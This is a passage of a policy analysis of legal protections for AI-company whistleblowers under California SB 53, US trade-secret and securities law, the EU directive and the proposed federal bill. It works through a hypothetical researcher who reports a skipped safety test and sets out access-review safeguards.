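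She can also ask a judge for a temporary order that could put her back at work before the case is decided. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the company can't put the order on hold by appealing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company of this size, so the main threat to the company is a lawsuit for damages. Contractors and outside evaluators get none of this protection.

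### Trade secrets, investors and Europe

A company could also threaten to sue the researcher for revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from trade-secret claims if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can therefore show a lawyer the test records before deciding what to do. But the immunity doesn't prevent the company from firing her or excuse breaking into files.

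Securities laws help if the company has misled its investors. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act sometimes protects AI employees, for example when a publicly traded company breaks securities law in marketing its technology. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies and their contractors who report shareholder fraud. Telling investors that a model passed a safety test the company skipped might be securities fraud, though skipping the test isn't fraud in itself.

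Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person, including through a contract, from contacting the agency about a possible violation. The SEC can enforce the rule even if nobody was silenced. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Whistleblowers have complained to the SEC about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, according to Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

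European law goes further. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, from August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, and any of their relatives whom the company might punish. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. She isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation. She also isn't liable for how she got the information, unless getting it was a crime in itself.

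The directive can also protect someone who goes public. She normally has to report to an authority first and wait three months, or six in some cases, for appropriate action. She can skip this step if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A researcher in San Francisco would probably have trouble using these protections, even if her company sells its models in Europe, because her employment has no connection with an EU country.

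### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and in June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

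The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

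The provision on security lapses would help people like Aschenbrenner, who took his memo about weak security to OpenAI's board. The only doubt is whether a board member counts as someone "working for the employer".

An employee who thinks her company has retaliated would complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't rule within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, damages and her legal costs. Her company couldn't use a contract to take away these rights or force her into arbitration first.

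OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the federal bill better than SB 53 because it protects more people for a wider range of disclosures. That's true in general, but SB 53 may be better for reporting a broken safety commitment. Companies' duty to follow their own frameworks comes from California law, and the federal bill doesn't cover violations of state law. An employee relying on the federal bill would have to argue that the broken commitment deceived the public in violation of federal law, or that the company ignored a substantial danger.

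Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose extending the bill to cover AI-related state laws. They would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they fear would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They write for two groups that campaign for stronger protection, but this criticism seems right, because an employee who knows that a test was skipped may not know what her managers did about it.

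Gitau and colleagues also worry about shares. Suppose the company dismisses a researcher who then loses $500,000 in pay and $2.5 million in unvested shares. If "back pay" means only salary, doubling it gives her $1 million, a third of what she lost. If it includes the shares, she gets $6 million. She might recover the shares as damages instead, but courts often treat such losses as speculative. They would write shares into the bill, so that an employee wouldn't have to risk her savings on a judge's interpretation of "back pay".

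The bill would leave two other pressures in place. It would make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report, but it wouldn't punish a company for asking staff to sign one. SB 53 already bars companies from making such agreements with covered employees. The bill also doesn't mention immigration status, although a researcher on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending.

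### One skipped test, three conversations

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco learns that her colleagues skipped a test the company had promised in its published framework. She tells California's attorney general on March 2, an outside evaluator working with the company on March 16, and a reporter on April 1. In the last column of the table, she works in Europe, the AI Act also required the test, and she goes to a European authority instead of the attorney general.

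| Whom she tells | California law | Trade-secret immunity | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Protected | Yes, if in confidence | Only if the company broke federal law or ignored a serious danger | Protected |
| Evaluator | Not protected | No | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Reporter | Not protected | No | Not protected | Only in an emergency, or if reporting to the authority was hopeless |

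The evaluator may be the person best able to tell her whether the missing test matters, and may already have the company's permission to see most of the results. But a private evaluator isn't a government official and has no authority inside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes an accord that OpenAI's president signed in late September 2026, which includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that wouldn't help an employee whose company thinks she told the evaluator too much.

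The evaluator is also at risk, because if his organization passes the news to the attorney general, the company can end the organization's access to its models, and SB 53 doesn't protect the organization. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who has access to a company's systems under a written agreement. Until then, the company could promise in its contract with the evaluator not to punish either side for discussing whether the company has kept its safety commitments.

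Her conversation with the reporter has the least protection. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had achieved nothing, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. They call such protection unprecedented in the US, but federal employees already have some protection when they give the press unclassified information. Achiam's objection has some force against the last condition, since an employee who distrusts both her company and its regulator could go straight to a newspaper. Europe's three-month wait is a cruder test, but a court can easily check whether it has been met. Under that rule, her conversation on April 1 would have come two months too soon.

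### When the company cites a handling violation

On April 10 the company dismisses her. It says she emailed the test schedule to the evaluator without approval and copied a test log to her personal account. It doesn't mention the attorney general, to whom she gave the log after copying it.

California law doesn't protect the email, so the company can punish her for it. But she can still win if she shows that her report to the attorney general contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the email alone. That would be hard to prove if five colleagues had sent similar emails and only got a warning. She can ask the court to order the company to hand over the colleagues' records, which someone who loses a government clearance usually can't do. If the company had dismissed all five, it would probably win, even though it skipped the test.

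It is harder to say whether the law protects her for copying the log, because SB 53 protects her for disclosing information but doesn't set out how she may collect it. A temporary court order wouldn't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Such conduct surely includes copying a thousand files about an unannounced model but not copying one log for the attorney general. Courts will have to decide the cases in between. She would have been safer reading only the files she was allowed to open and telling the attorney general which log to request, though that works only if the company still has the log when the request arrives.

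How the company found the copy may also matter. Suppose it searched her account only because it had heard about her report, and would not have dismissed her without that search. Read literally, SB 53 then favors her, because the company has to show that it would have dismissed her "even if" she had not made the report. The company would answer that copying the log was an independent reason to dismiss her, however it found out. Accepting that answer would let a company respond to any report by searching the account of the person who made it, but rejecting it would make that person very hard to dismiss for anything the search turned up.

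The company dismissed her 39 days after her report, and that timing would help her a little. California presumes retaliation in some cases when an employer acts within 90 days, and Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal bill. The employer can rebut the presumption, so its main effect is to make the company produce its evidence early.

### Safeguards for decisions about access

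A lawsuit may take years, but most of the damage happens in the first few weeks. A company could prevent some of that damage with rules about how it removes an employee's access, whether or not the law requires them.

The easiest rule to adopt is to give the employee written reasons. President Clinton's 1995 order entitles federal employees to them when an agency revokes a clearance, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires AI companies to give them. The Defense and State departments used to suspend people for long periods without telling them why. The reasons should name the rule, the file and the date, because "breach of trust" alone is too vague for the employee to answer. Written reasons also keep the company from changing its story. An inspector general could show that the Secret Service's grounds for suspending Robert MacQueen were a pretext partly because the agency's later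 notice didn't mention them.

It also helps if the person deciding the employee's case doesn't work for the people she criticized. Gimble praised the Pentagon's separate security offices for this reason. But the office that suspended Richard Barlow relied on his supervisor's memo, and MacQueen's boss controlled what the Secret Service's security chief knew. So the person deciding should see the original logs, and should ask who first named the employee and whether that person knew about her complaint. Almost everyone in an AI company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so if her complaint is about the chief executive, the decision should go to an independent director or an outside lawyer. LawAI has a similar worry about reporting channels run by lawyers who work for the company, or by an executive who might be the one accused.

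Someone independent should then review any removal of access that comes soon after a report. A federal employee can't ask an inspector general to examine a suspension until it has lasted a year. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to let courts step in early, as SB 53 does. The aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows already lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement, so the bill may be stronger here than they suggest. A company could act faster than an inspector general or a court by having a reviewer examine, within two weeks, every removal that comes less than 90 days after a report. The reviewer should be able to restore access, not just recommend it as an inspector general would.

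These protections fail if the evidence is lost. Barlow lost access to the intelligence on Pakistan that might have proved him right. Security logs that nobody can overwrite, which RAND suggests, would preserve part of the record. The company should also keep the disputed test results and the messages the employee's managers wrote about her, and leave a copy with an outside law firm so that nobody she has accused controls it.

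Someone should also decide who may receive reports containing secrets, and tell employees, before one of them has such a report to make. The NSA told Russell Tice that even the congressional intelligence committees weren't cleared for his information. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for an independent organization with relevant expertise to hear employees' concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the two groups behind the proposed amendments, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Insiders can use it to ask how such tests normally work, but not to ask a question that depends on a secret result. If the NSA gets what it wants on cryptography, some of the results will be classified, and the attorney general's staff in California may not be cleared to see them.

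The last safeguard is to publish counts. DHS and the Defense Department couldn't say how many revocations they had proposed. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized annual information about reports from covered employees. This information will show how many people reported, but not what happened to them. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI asked whether it had dismissed other people who raised safety concerns, which is closer to what outsiders need to know.

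Suppose a company with 5,000 employees removes 50 people's access in a year for suspected breaches, and 40 employees make safety reports. If reporting made no difference, each of the 40 would have about a 0.25% chance of losing access within 90 days of reporting, and the company could expect 0.1 such cases. Six cases would be alarming but wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who work on safety handle more sensitive files and some may have reported because they knew they were in trouble. An outsider could, however, examine six cases one by one. Companies with few reports would have to give the figures to an auditor instead of publishing them, since a count of one might identify the person.

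### Suspected spies and convenient complaints

A company that suspects an employee of spying needs to cut off her access immediately, and all of these safeguards let it do so because the review comes afterward. The company can also delay giving her the reasons if they would reveal its detection methods, as long as the reviewer sees them immediately. It has no similar urgency to stop her pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suspending such an engineer for a month on full pay, with shares still vesting, would cost about $46,000, which is very little for a company protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Continued pay would have spared several FBI employees the worst part of their suspensions.

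Heavy penalties for retaliation could make a company too slow to act against a real spy. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose prison sentences for individual managers, of up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. Prosecutors would have to prove an intent to retaliate, so an honest security officer should be safe. But an officer who has an hour to decide whether to lock out a critic may not feel safe, and might wait for proof that a real spy would not leave. The fine seems better than the prison sentence because the company pays it, rather than the officer.

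Bad-faith reports are a harder problem. For example, an engineer who has been copying files might learn that the security team is asking about him and send the attorney general a complaint about a skipped test. If he made the complaint up, he isn't protected, because he had no reasonable cause to believe it. EU countries must also punish people who knowingly make false reports. But if the company did skip the test, his report is useful whatever his motive, and the law should protect him from punishment for making it.

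Filing a complaint shouldn't protect an employee from punishment for copying files. The company's best defense against a claim of retaliation is a record showing that its investigation began before the complaint. If the security team opened a file on February 20 and the employee complained on March 2, the complaint can't have caused the investigation. The company could send a dated copy of each new investigation file to an outside law firm, so that nobody can accuse it of changing the date later. Honest companies will lose some cases they should have won if they keep poor records.

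A dated file doesn't help when an employee's complaint prompts a search that uncovers something serious. If the search shows that he has been sending model weights to a competitor, no sensible court would order the company to take him back. If it shows only that he once forwarded a schedule without approval, the company should have to show that it has dismissed people who did the same but never complained. Even an honest reviewer would find it hard to judge a breach between those two, such as taking home a confidential design to prove that it is unsafe.
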